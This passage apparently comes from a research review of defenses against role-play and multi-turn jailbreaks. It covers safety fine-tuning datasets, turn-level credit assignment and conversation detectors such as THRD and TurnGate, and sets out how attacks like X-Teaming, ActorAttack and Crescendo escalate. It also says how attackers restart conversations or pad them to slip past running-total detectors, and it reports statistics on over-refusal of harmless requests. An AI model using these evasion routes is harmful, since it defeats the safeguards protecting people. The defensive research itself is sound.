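In Llama, much of the scenario's effect passed through three attention heads in a single layer. Attention heads are small units that each move information between tokens. Replacing the three heads' outputs with those recorded without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points, and doing the same to random groups of heads had no comparable effect. These heads are a much narrower target than a whole layer, but finding them required running the same request with and without the scenario. Chowdhury and colleagues offer the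 result as an explanation, not a finished defense, and did not test attackers who knew about any of these edits. A detector like the one in Bosco and Srinivasan's system could in principle limit the edits to suspicious prompts, which might avoid most of the harm to ordinary users.

### Training on role-play attacks

Safety training on role-play attacks requires neither a detector nor access to activations at run time. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues collected jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations and used them to generate new attacks for training. They paired the attacks with harmless prompts in the same style, so that the model would have to learn to refuse based on content rather than style.

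The harmless prompts matter here for the same reason as in the detector's training data. Without them, every role-play prompt in the training set would be an attack, and role-play itself would become a cue for refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to cues in the training data that a model learns to associate with refusing. Some of these cues are harmful and others are harmless, and the model ends up refusing harmless requests that contain the harmless ones. The paper's remedy is to account for these triggers explicitly during safety training.

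Some newer training methods reportedly cause little increase in over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes ABS-Align, a method intended to spread safety behavior more widely through the model. The paper tests it against ten black-box attacks, which need no access to the model's weights, including role-play and appeals to authority. Over-refusal rose slightly on Gemma-2-2B and stayed the same or fell slightly on the other models, including Qwen-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. An average over ten attacks can hide a weak result on role-play, and the tests give little evidence of how the method would hold up against an attacker who studies the trained model and looks for a new type of attack.

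There is indirect evidence that safety training stops familiar personas more reliably than new ones. A persona attack that succeeded on 97.0% of requests to Mistral-7B succeeded on only 1.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and Bosco and Srinivasan attribute the difference to Llama's heavier safety training. None of their attacks worked on Qwen2.5-7B. Yet Chowdhury and colleagues cut refusals of AdvBench requests from 87.9% to 5.9% on the same Llama model, and from 96.5% to 5.7% on the same Qwen model, with only four prompts that described professional settings in ordinary professional language. The comparison is loose because the studies scored replies differently and a reply that doesn't refuse may still be harmless, but the gap is large.

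Training a model to play characters can also undo safety training. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) fine-tuned three open models to play ten roles, and the models became worse at refusing harmful requests with both admirable characters such as Stephen Hawking and villains such as Gaston. A company therefore could not avoid the problem by offering only pleasant characters. It would have to repeat the safety training, or mix it into the role-play training, each time it trained a new character.

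Safety and role-play quality conflict most directly when a model plays a villain. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes a trade-off between them that is particular to villains, and cites earlier work in which aggressive content filtering made models considerably worse at creative writing. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how faithfully leading models portray characters across the moral spectrum. They played good characters well and antagonists consistently worse, especially deceitful, manipulative or selfish ones. The paper attributes this to safety training, which is reasonable because those traits are close to the opposite of what developers train an assistant to be. However, comparing finished models cannot fully separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of their training. Deceit in a villain's dialogue is usually harmless, but over-refusal tests would not detect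 that a model has lost the ability to write it, because the model writes a dull villain instead of refusing.

### Restating the rules inside the persona's prompt

The easiest defense is to write limits into the character's description, for example by adding that the character never gives instructions for causing serious harm. The character can then refuse in its own voice. Whether this works depends first on who writes the persona. If the company does, the added rule is part of the instructions that the model ranks above the user's. An attacker who writes the persona, in a user message or in the system prompt of an open model, will leave the rule out, and the company then has to rely on its earlier instructions, which may no longer work.

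The direct evidence for safety reminders is much weaker than for steering. Neither Bosco and Srinivasan nor Chowdhury and colleagues tested one, so their attack success rates cannot be used to estimate its effect. A reminder's position probably matters, since a refusal example worked far better at the end of a many-shot prompt than at the start, and a reminder in a persona's system prompt comes at the start.

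In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play tests, adding instructions after the request raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points when the prompt already contained a scenario, while adding a persona to the scenario and instructions raised it by 12.4 points. If the last thing a model reads has the most influence on how it begins its reply, these results give another reason to doubt that the character's description is a good place for a rule meant to counter such instructions. Repeating the rule after the user's message would probably be more effective, but it would interrupt the fiction in every turn.

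A reminder could also lead the model to give a disclaimer and then the harmful answer in character, the pattern that undermined refusal steering. A fair test would score whole replies, include harmless role-play with villains, and let the attacker read the reminder and write personas that give the model reasons to disregard it. Until someone runs such a test, a company has little basis for estimating how much protection a reminder provides.

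## Safety training on multi-turn conversations

Safety training on role-play attacks usually pairs one prompt with one reply. To prepare models for multi-turn attacks, some researchers train them on whole conversations. This works well against the attack that produced the conversations but much less reliably against others. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on safety data from an automated attack called ActorAttack. ActorAttack then succeeded on 21.4% of harmful requests, down from 79.0% before the training. The researchers' own attack, also called X-Teaming, succeeded on 91.8%, up from 85.5%.

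### Why refusal may not carry over from single messages

Common safety training methods score a complete reply to a fixed prompt. In direct preference optimization, for example, the developer supplies a harmful request with a safe reply and a harmful one, and adjusts the weights until the safe reply becomes relatively more likely. In a conversation, what the model reads at turn t is everything so far:

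h_t = (u_1, a_1, …, u_(t−1), a_(t−1), u_t)

A training set of single prompts contains no histories of earlier user messages and model replies. *TRACE*, which proposes a training method of the same name, proves that the training score alone therefore guarantees nothing about safety in conversations. Two models can have identical scores even though one gives an unsafe reply at every turn of a conversation and the other never does. This is a worst case, and some of the safety learned from single prompts does carry over to conversations in real models.

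Small risks also add up over the turns of a conversation, as they do over repeated attempts. If each turn has at least a 5% chance of an unsafe reply, ten turns have at least a 40% chance of at least one.

The same paper works out when training on single prompts would help. It bounds the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation by

[1 − ρ · (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L

B is the original model's total risk over the conversation, and ρ is the share of that risk in situations that match a training example with the same harmful intent. Training cuts the probability of unsafe text in the matching examples by a factor of e^Δ. The slack ε is how much that probability can differ between a matching example and the real conversation. L is any risk that training adds elsewhere.

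Suppose training makes unsafe text 20 times less likely (Δ = 3) and matches 80% of the risk. If ε is 0.5, the bound is about 31% of B, plus L. If ε is 1.5, the exponent is zero and the bound shows no improvement, even though the training was just as strong. The theorem formalizes the intuition that refusal carries over only if the conversation still resembles the training request in the ways that matter to the model. Its practical use is limited because ρ and ε depend on the attack, and a developer cannot know them for an attack that does not exist yet. B also measures the original model on the conversations that the trained model gets into, so a smaller bound does not prove that training made the model safer.

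### Making the training conversations

Researchers usually start with a list of harmful requests. For each one, an attacker model holds an escalating conversation with a target model, and a judge model scores the target's replies. When the judge finds a harmful reply, another model writes a safe replacement. The researchers then fine-tune a model on a mix of the repaired conversations and ordinary ones.

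*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeMTData, one of the first such datasets, built from an attack called ActorAttack (renamed ActorBreaker in a later version of the paper). The attack picks people, books or organizations connected to a harmful subject, asks innocuous questions about them, and moves toward the subject over up to five messages. The attacker model can write all its questions in advance by guessing the target's replies. These questions succeeded on 72.7% of requests on average across five models, compared with 81.2% when the attacker could revise them. The attack therefore relies mostly on a weakness the models share, and only a little on adapting to a particular target.

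For the training data, the researchers took 600 harmful instructions, removed any that overlapped with their test set, and ran the attack against a DeepSeek model. They inserted a refusal at the first turn where the judge found harm. This gave 1,680 safety samples, which they combined with twice as much general instruction data.

Replacing one reply leaves the earlier ones in place, and some may already be partly harmful. In one published X-Teaming conversation, the judge scored the target's first three replies 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the 5 counted as a jailbreak. If a developer trains on every assistant message in such a conversation, the model also learns to produce the replies that led up to the harm. Ackerman and Panickssery avoided a similar problem in their many-shot training by training only on the last message.

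### What the ActorAttack data achieved

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it with ActorAttack on HarmBench requests. They also measured the model's performance in mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and conversation (MT-Bench, scored out of 10).

| Safety samples in training | ActorAttack success | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
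| None (original model) | 78% | 77.9 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 6.61 |
| 500 | 34% | 75.5 | 55.5 | 66.8 | 6.1 |
| 1,680 | 32% | 73.3 | 52.4 | 66.9 | 6.0 |

Nearly all of the reduction in attack success came from the first 500 samples. The next 1,180 lowered it by two more points and roughly doubled the losses in mathematics and coding. The coding loss is uncertain because it amounts to only ten of HumanEval's 164 problems. MMLU scores did not fall, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the losses. None of the four benchmarks measures over-refusal.

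The training method mattered as much as the data, and a large improvement did not require multi-turn data. The researchers also tried circuit breakers, a technique that trains a model so that its internal state is disrupted when it begins to produce harmful text. Circuit breakers lowered ActorAttack's success rate to 28.0% with single-turn data, slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning achieved with multi-turn data, and to 16.5% with multi-turn data.

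These results show that the model learned to refuse new requests made with the same attack that had generated the training data.

### Attacks that the training data did not contain

Rahman and colleagues tested the same safety data against other attackers. The table gives attack success on HarmBench for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Attack | Original model | After training on ActorAttack data |
|---|---|---|
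| ActorAttack | 79.0% | 21.4% |
| Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |

The protection extended to Crescendo, which was also absent from the training data, so novelty alone cannot explain the failure against X-Teaming. X-Teaming is also a much more intensive attack. One model plans several approaches to each request, each with its own invented user and setting, and a second model carries them out. GPT-4o scores every reply from 1 to 5, and when a score drops, the attacker rewrites its message. The standard version tries up to ten plans of up to seven turns, whereas ActorAttack uses three conversations of up to five turns.

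Varying this effort changed the results greatly. With ten plans and no rewriting, X-Teaming succeeded against the trained model on 19.5% of requests when conversations could last two turns and on 92.7% when they could last eight. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 41 requests, so they are rough, but chance cannot explain a gap that wide. A developer who tested the trained model only with short conversations would have thought it was fairly safe.

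### XGuard-Train

Rahman and colleagues then used X-Teaming to build a much larger dataset, XGuard-Train. They took 10,000 harmful requests in 13 categories, gave each two to five attack plans, and ran them against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, which produced 30,695 conversations averaging 5.1 turns. To avoid curt, generic refusals, the replacement replies explain why the request is harmful and fit the flow of the conversation.

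They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three mixtures: general instruction data alone, the same data with SafeMTData, and the same data with about 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations. The table gives attack success rates, the share of GSM8K problems solved, and the error rate on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model and safety data | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | X-Teaming, largest budget | GSM8K | XSTest errors |
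|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 44.0% | 80.5% | – | 59% | 24.0% |
| Llama, SafeMTData | 8.9% | 49.1% | 93.7% | 57% | 28.7% |
| Llama, XGuard-Train | 18.9% | 22.6% | 52.2% | 59% | 28.0% |
| Qwen, none | 21.4% | 79.2% | – | 70% | 34.9% |
| Qwen, SafeMTData | 8.8% | 77.4% | – | 33% | 36.2% |
| Qwen, XGuard-Train | 18.2% | 40.9% | – | 63% | 27.8% |

Each dataset gave the best protection against the attack that produced it. Training Llama on XGuard-Train also more than halved the success rate of ActorAttack, even though the dataset contained no ActorAttack examples. On Qwen, that rate fell only from 21.4% to 18.2%. Rahman and colleagues describe SafeMTData as over-optimized for ActorAttack, but their own XGuard-Train has a milder version of the same problem.

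The two X-Teaming columns reflect an inconsistency in the paper. Its text gives an attack success rate of 22.6% for the Llama model trained on XGuard-Train, while its results table gives 52.2% and marks that figure as using the largest budget, with 50 plans, ten turns and five rounds of rewriting. The lower figure presumably comes from the standard budget. If so, an attacker with a larger budget but no new technique more than doubles its success rate against the trained model. The paper's headline improvement of 28.3% over SafeMTData uses the lower figures and is the relative drop in the average success rate of the two attacks, from 29.0% to 20.8%.

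Training on SafeMTData cut the Qwen model's mathematics accuracy by more than half, a loss ordinary users would probably notice. XGuard-Train lowered scores much less on both models, although coding scores fell by four or five points. On a benchmark of 13 known single-turn jailbreaks, XGuard-Train raised the rate of harmful replies from 10.0% to 18.0% on Llama but lowered it from 8.75% to 5.5% on Qwen.

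The effect on over-refusal is unclear. The paper reports XSTest as 100 minus "refusal accuracy", a single number that appears to combine refusing harmless questions with answering harmful ones. This number rose by four points on Llama and fell by seven on Qwen. XSTest also consists of single questions, so it would not detect a model that had started refusing harmless requests in long conversations. A nurse who asks increasingly specific questions about overdoses over ten messages looks much like an attacker. Neither dataset was paired with harmless conversations chosen to resemble its attacks. An unrelated defense also called *TRACE*, by Miah and colleagues, included 600 such conversations in its training.

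Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *THRD* that fixed training data cannot easily cover the combinations of messages that an adaptive attacker can use. The results on Qwen support this, but those on Llama suggest that broader data can help. Neither dataset has been tested against an attacker that adapted its overall method to the training, although X-Teaming revises its messages after each refusal.

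### Training without conversations

If training data from one attack mostly protects against that attack, a developer might try to strengthen refusal in general. *TRACE* does this using only single-turn requests, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one. Its innovation is how it chooses which words of a reply get the most training.

The method compares the original model with a copy from which researchers have removed the refusal direction. For each token of the safe reply, the difference r between the two log-probabilities measures how much the token depends on the model's tendency to refuse. In "I cannot help", the word "cannot" has a large difference and "I" has a small one, so methods that weight each token by its own score emphasize "cannot". But the model has to begin the refusal before it can continue it. *TRACE* therefore gives each token credit for what follows:

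G_j = r_j + λ · G_(j+1)

If λ is 0.9 and the differences are 0.5 for "I" and 2 for "cannot", then, ignoring the rest of the reply, "cannot" gets a weight of 2 and "I" gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, so the opening word now has the higher weight. On the harmful reply, the method suppresses only the tokens that have become most likely relative to the original model and their likely substitutes.

The paper tested five open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters against seven multi-turn attacks. *TRACE* had the lowest attack success in all 35 combinations, with a mean of 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for previous methods. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by at most 1.23 points. This is good evidence that single-turn data can protect against multi-turn attacks when the training targets the right tokens. However, more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded on average, and neither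 benchmark measures over-refusal.

### Which turn to penalize

Fine-tuning on repaired conversations treats the reply that the judge marked as harmful as the point where the model went wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from the outcome of its own conversations, and it is less obvious where it went wrong. *MTSA* (2025) trains an attacker model and a target model against each other in rounds, so that the attacks change as the target improves, and it takes rewards at later turns into account.

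Safety training on multi-turn conversations has to determine which replies to penalize for a harmful outcome, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose a model answers four harmless-looking questions and then gives harmful instructions in its fifth reply, and the reward is −1 for that reply and 0 for the others. A common approach trains each reply on the sum of its own reward and all later ones, so all five replies receive −1. This discourages the model from answering the first question, even though most people who ask it mean no harm. Training each reply only on its own reward avoids this side effect but doesn't teach the model to change course at turn three or four, when it could still stop the escalation.

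*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) estimates how much each turn contributed to a successful attack and uses the estimates to train a stronger attacker. It then uses the same estimates to build preference data for individual turns, which a developer can use to train the defending model.

### How much history an attack needs

The right credit for early turns depends partly on whether the attack still needs them. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this by taking finished attacks, deleting the attacker's earliest messages, and sending the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target model wrote new replies, and a judge scored the result. If the attack originally reached score v_j at turn j, and replaying only its last k messages reaches ṽ_k, the effective horizon is

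H = min { k : ṽ_k ≥ v_j − ε }

where ε is the largest drop in score that the researchers accept. An attack with an effective horizon of 2 needs only its last two messages. Dividing H by j gives a ratio that is comparable across attacks of different lengths.

In one five-turn X-Teaming attack, the conversation moved from a neutral question about inequality to demeaning remarks about poorer people. The last message alone scored 4 out of 5, and the last two together scored 5, the same as the full attack. The effective horizon was therefore 2 of the 5 turns, a ratio of 0.4.

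To get enough long attacks, the researchers ran X-Teaming against Llama-3.3-70B on 1,500 harmful requests. The 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.512, or about two and a half messages. Attacks from TROJail, which trains its attacker with reinforcement learning, had ratios of about 0.5 to 0.6 for three or more turns. Two-turn attacks averaged 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so these averages imply that the last message alone was enough in about 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks.

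The method probably underestimates how much history matters. Wei and colleagues try several lengths of history and keep the shortest that works, so a lucky reply to a short version counts as a success. They acknowledge that repeated replays would be more reliable. They also point out that the attacker may have needed the deleted turns to discover the later messages, even if those messages now work on the target without them.

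Even so, the result seems inconsistent with the idea that attacks succeed because of a long, gradual buildup. It agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the user's latest message. Based on this result, a developer could also add the last two or three turns of each attack to the training data as a separate conversation, because a model might otherwise learn to refuse only after a long escalation. Wei and colleagues did not test this change.

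### How far back rewards must reach

Wei and colleagues first applied the idea to training attackers. Whereas TROJail gives every message in a successful attack the same credit for the outcome, they kept full credit within the effective horizon and multiplied the credit of earlier messages by a factor β. Setting β to 0 improved attack success in five of nine tests and reduced it in four. Setting β between 0.1 and 0.3, chosen separately for each target model, improved it in all nine, by 6.9 points on average.

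The gain is less certain than that suggests. On one target and benchmark, attack success was 84.4% with the original method, compared with 90.2% with β at 0.1, 73.8% at 0.2 and 58.8% at 0.3. Such large changes between neighboring settings suggest that the result also depends on random variation between training runs.

For defenses, they used TurnGate, a separate model that decides at each turn whether to let a conversation continue. TurnGate normally trains each decision on all later rewards. Wei and colleagues limited this to the next K turns:

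A_i = r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_(i+K), stopping at the end of the conversation.

With K = 0, the model learns each decision only from that decision's reward. K affects only the training signal, so the model still reads the whole conversation. The researchers trained eight versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with K from 0 to 6 and with no limit. They scored each version with F1, which here combines letting harmless conversations through with blocking harmful ones at the right turn, and gives partial credit for blocking too early.

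The apparent benefit of long-range rewards was almost entirely due to differences in calibration. Longer windows generally did better when every version blocked at a fixed score of 0.5, but that threshold was too high for the versions trained with short windows, which produced lower scores overall. With a threshold chosen for each version on separate validation data, F1 was 0.661 with K = 0, 0.664 with no limit, and between 0.659 and 0.664 for every other version. The chance that the model ranks a harmful turn above a harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.810 with K = 0 and 0.809 with no limit.

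This careful result covers a narrow case. TurnGate receives a reward for each decision, which makes it much easier to work out which turn was to blame. It also learned from recorded conversations, in which its decisions could not change what the user said next. A chat model's reply at turn two affects turn three, so rewards from later turns may matter more when the model being trained also writes the replies. All eight versions used the same random seed, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

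### Attackers who start again

Wei and colleagues also gave failed attacks five more turns against six models, including recent commercial ones. Attackers either continued the same conversation or started a new one with only the messages needed to reach their most successful point, and continued from there. With X-Teaming, continuing raised attack success by an average of 8.8 percentage points and restarting by 17.4, for a similar total number of messages. On GPT-5.6 Luna, success was 13.8% after the first five turns, 22.0% after continuing and 33.9% after restarting.

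A model's earlier refusals seem to help it keep refusing, and an attacker can remove them by opening a new conversation. Training on repaired conversations teaches a model to refuse at the end of a dialogue it can read in full, but the model still has no record of an attack that began in another conversation. Only a system that tracks accounts across conversations could link the two conversations.

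## Detectors that judge the whole conversation

A developer who does not want to rely on the chat model's own refusals can add a detector that reads the conversation at every turn, estimates how harmful it has become, and allows or blocks the reply. Some research detectors stop nearly all the multi-turn attacks in their tests. Ma and colleagues' THRD system cut one attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 86.7% to 1.6%. But the attackers in such tests are mostly programs that have no information about the detector. THRD's analysis also took about 22 seconds per message on Llama-3-8B.

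### Scoring each message and adding up the scores

Suppose an attacker wants a fraudulent charity appeal, and a detector scores each message from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful). A detector that treats messages separately might block anything above 0.7. Another design keeps a running total in which older messages gradually fade:

A_t = λ · A_(t−1) + s_t

Here s_t is the score of the message at turn t, and λ is the share of the old total that carries over. In the invented conversation below, λ is 0.8 and the detector blocks when the total passes 1.2.

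| Turn | What the user asks for | Message score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice on what makes charity appeals persuasive | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | A sample appeal for flood victims | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 3 | A charity name that donors could mistake for a famous one | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | A version that sends donations to a personal account | 0.6 | 1.24 |

No single message reaches 0.7, so the per-message detector allows all four. The running total passes 1.2 at the fourth message, so the running-total detector withholds the reply to that message.

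The same rule causes false alarms in long harmless chats. If a crime novelist's messages each score 0.25, the total rises toward 1.25 and passes the limit at the fifteenth message, although none of them scored as high as the attacker's second. With λ at 1, earlier scores never fade, so the detector would block the novelist at the fifth message and a cook whose messages each score 0.05 at the twenty-fifth.

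Lowering λ protects these users, but it also helps a patient attacker. Even with λ at 0.8, an attacker who sends three unrelated questions before the last request lowers the total at that request to 0.93, and the request goes through.

Per-message detectors also raise more false alarms in longer chats. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 26% of harmless 30-message conversations. A detector that can block at any turn therefore needs a very low error rate per turn, or a threshold that depends on conversation length.

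Giving an existing classifier more text is simpler than keeping a running total. *SpecGuard* (2026) argues that this does not solve the problem, because guard models like Llama Guard do not use the order of the turns in their verdicts even when they receive the full history.

### A single-prompt detector applied to conversations

Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues tested whether a detector built for single prompts still works on conversations. They kept the scoring rule of GradSafe, the gradient-based detector, but slid a window over the user's messages, scored the text in each window, and gave the conversation the highest window score. With a window of one message, GradSafe scores each message separately. In the accumulated version, it scores all the user's messages as one text.

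The attacks were 537 conversations written by human jailbreakers and the 149 successful Crescendo conversations. The harmless conversations were sampled from WildChat to match the lengths of the human-written attacks. The table gives the chance that the detector ranks an attack above a harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Text scored at a time | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
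|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Two messages | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Three messages | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven messages | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All messages together | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, more context made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to harmless messages in the same window pulling the gradient away from the harmful direction. The pattern held even in conversations with seven or more user messages, where a two-message window scored 0.86 and the full history 0.74. Checking one message at a time worked best overall, but it still caught only 51% of human attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate.

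The Crescendo scores below 0.5 mean that successful attacks looked more harmless to the detector than ordinary chats did. The attacking program writes in neutral, formal language, and the harmful content usually appears in the model's reply, which the detector never reads. Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates or heated discussion, and the researchers kept them because real traffic contains them. Keeping them probably makes the detector look somewhat worse than it is, but it cannot explain the gap between Crescendo and the human attacks, because the researchers scored both against the same chats.

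Dilution does not explain the Qwen results either, because scoring the whole history worked best there, though every setting was close to guessing. Three attempted repairs on Llama all did worse than the original detector: subtracting the score of the surrounding context, removing directions typical of harmless conversation, and building the reference direction from multi-turn attacks.

Llama Guard 3 scored 0.45 on the human attacks and 0.15 on Crescendo with a three-message window. The test was harsh because the researchers gave Llama Guard only the user's messages, and it normally reads replies as well.

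None of these attacks, including Crescendo, had been adapted to the detector. Sheta and colleagues assumed that an attacker might suspect there was a detector but would not know its reference direction or threshold. An attacker who knew them could presumably do better. The test shows that joining messages into one text can hide an attack. It is weaker evidence against systems that judge each turn separately and combine the results, or that read the replies.

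### THRD: combining judgments without training

THRD needs no training, because it consists of prompts to an existing language model and a formula that combines the answers. One prompt scores the latest message from 1 to 5. Another asks whether the whole conversation is heading toward harm. A third, which runs only in riskier situations, asks whether the model's reply might help an attacker later. The formula for the current turn is

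F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √(α·H² + β·E²)

R is the score of the latest message. H comes from the judgment of the conversation and E from the judgment of the reply, both made at the previous turn. H and E are each zero if the verdict was safe and a fixed positive number otherwise, and α and β are weights. A total of up to 2.0 gets a normal answer, one between 2.0 and 3.5 gets a guarded answer, and anything higher gets a refusal.

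Suppose, for illustration, that an unsafe history makes the square root equal to 2. A message that scores 3 would get a guarded answer after a clean history, where F is 3, but a refusal after the unsafe one, where F is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The factor in front of the root shrinks as R grows, so the history matters most when the latest message looks mild.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B against X-Teaming and Tempest, an attack that explores many branches of a conversation. For comparison, they applied two single-prompt defenses, PROACT and SAGE, separately at each turn. The table gives attack success on HarmBench and the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

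| Model and defense | X-Teaming | Tempest | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen, SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen, THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama, none | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama, PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama, SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama, THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

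The single-prompt defenses handled Tempest well but let through many more X-Teaming attacks, which suggests that Tempest's messages often look harmful on their own. A developer who tested only against Tempest would see little reason to build a detector that reads the conversation history.

The researchers also removed parts of THRD to see what each contributed. With the message score alone, X-Teaming's success on Llama was 33.3%, so reading messages one at a time stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Also judging the conversation and the replies stopped most of the rest. THRD refused 18.0% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29.1% on Llama at the first turn, and most of the others at the second. These attacks can be detected quite early, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that a successful attack usually needs only its last few messages.

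Ma and colleagues also tested whether the order of the turns matters by shuffling the conversation history before THRD read it. Tempest's success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. They take this as confirmation that THRD relies on order, but the test used 100 requests, so each difference is less than one request. The contents of the earlier turns seem to matter far more than their order.

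THRD is currently too slow for ordinary chat. On a single consumer graphics card, the analysis took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama, mostly because the model had to reason about the whole conversation. Better hardware could cut the delay, and Ma and colleagues suggest compressing the history or merging two of the prompts.

The false-alarm rates look acceptable, at 2.8 points above the undefended model in both cases, but XSTest consists of single questions, and the THRD features that are riskiest for harmless users only appear in longer conversations. After one refusal, THRD refuses every later message in that conversation. This rule lowered X-Teaming's success on Llama from 5.15% to 1.59%, but it also means a single false alarm ends a harmless user's session. THRD also adds a penalty when the score has not fallen for three turns, even if it has not risen. A harmless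 chat with three messages in a row at 2 would therefore move from normal to guarded answers. The researchers concede that permanent refusal may be too conservative for general-purpose products.

X-Teaming and Tempest adapt to the model's replies, but neither had information about THRD's prompts or formula. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks optimized against those prompts and that formula could work better, as could attacks spread over many more turns. THRD checks the model's reply only after the user has received it, so this check can only make the next turn stricter. Even an unoptimized attack can therefore succeed if it needs just one harmful reply and the other two prompts miss it.

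### A learned boundary between safe and unsafe conversations

A hand-written formula reduces a conversation to one or two risk scores, so it can give a novelist and a fraudster the same total. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu et al., 2026) instead represents the conversation as a state made of many numbers, which can also reflect what the conversation is about.

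The idea comes from control theory, where engineers use it to keep machines such as robots out of dangerous positions. Each new message u moves the conversation from state x to a new state f(x, u), and a successful attack is a path into an unsafe region. A neural network, the neural barrier function h, learns from multi-turn conversations where the boundary of that region lies. In simplified form, the filter lets a message through only if

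h(f(x, u)) ≥ 0

where h is positive on the safe side of the boundary and negative on the other. If a conversation starts in the safe region and every permitted message keeps it there, it can never leave, however long it gets. Control theorists call this property invariance. It suits gradual attacks, because the test concerns where a message would lead and not how harmful it sounds.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the two learned parts. If the network classifies a harmful conversation as safe, the filter will allow it at every turn, and nothing in the mathematics will reveal the error. Physical systems obey known laws that engineers can measure, but nobody has comparable laws for how a message changes a conversation.

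The filter did less well in an outside comparison than its theory suggests. Miah and colleagues tested six existing defenses, including Hu and colleagues' filter, against seven multi-turn attacks. The attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time on average against the undefended model and 31.4% against the strongest of the six, so their average success rate against the filter must have been at least 31.4%. Miah and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may have trained or tuned the filter poorly. However, they used published attacks that nobody had redesigned to get around the filter's boundary. The filter scores a numerical summary of the conversation, which should take much less time than THRD's written analysis.

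### TurnGate: choosing when to block

TurnGate, the monitor that Wei and colleagues retrained in their study of rewards, reads the chat model's reply before the user receives it. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Turn Too Late* that a detector that reads only the user's messages has to guess whether a conversation needs blocking. Two users can ask the same chemistry questions, and one may get general explanations while the other gets usable detail, in which case only the second conversation needs blocking. An exchange classifier reads the reply for much the same reason.

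The researchers define the right moment to block as the "closure turn". This is the first turn at which the conversation, including the unsent reply, contains enough information for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal g:

t* = min { t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }

Suff is 1 when the information is sufficient, and x_t is everything up to and including the reply under review. If the information never becomes sufficient, t* is infinite and TurnGate should never block.

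This turns detection into a problem of when to stop. The researchers' objective rewards the monitor for leaving a harmless conversation alone and for blocking exactly at the closure turn, t*. It penalizes the monitor for interrupting a harmless conversation, missing that turn, or blocking an attack too early. They tried several ways to reduce the early-blocking penalty for near misses. If closure comes at turn 5 and the monitor blocks at turn 4, it receives the full penalty under the strictest version, 20% of it under a linear version, and 36% under a squared one.

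The costs imply a threshold. Ignoring later turns, let p be the probability that the reply under review completes an attack. Blocking is then better than passing when

p > (u_ben + c_fp) / (u_ben + c_fp + u_hit + c_miss)

where u_ben and u_hit are the rewards for leaving harmless users alone and for a timely block, and c_fp and c_miss are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If all four are 1, the monitor should block above 50%. If a miss costs 17, it should block above 10%. A company that handles questions about chemical weapons and one that handles spam might therefore want very different thresholds from the same monitor.

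The monitor's probability also has to reflect how rare attacks are. Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations. Attacks are far rarer than that in real traffic, so a company would have to recalibrate the monitor on its own conversations before using it.

To build the harmful conversations, the researchers ran an automated attacker against commercial models, with goals from chemistry and cybersecurity. It tried several questions at each step, followed the most promising branch, and backed up after refusals, until an evaluator judged that it had collected enough. The harmless conversations started from harmless requests with the same technical vocabulary, so TurnGate could not succeed by reacting to technical words. Shen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, first on the label for each turn and then with reinforcement learning.

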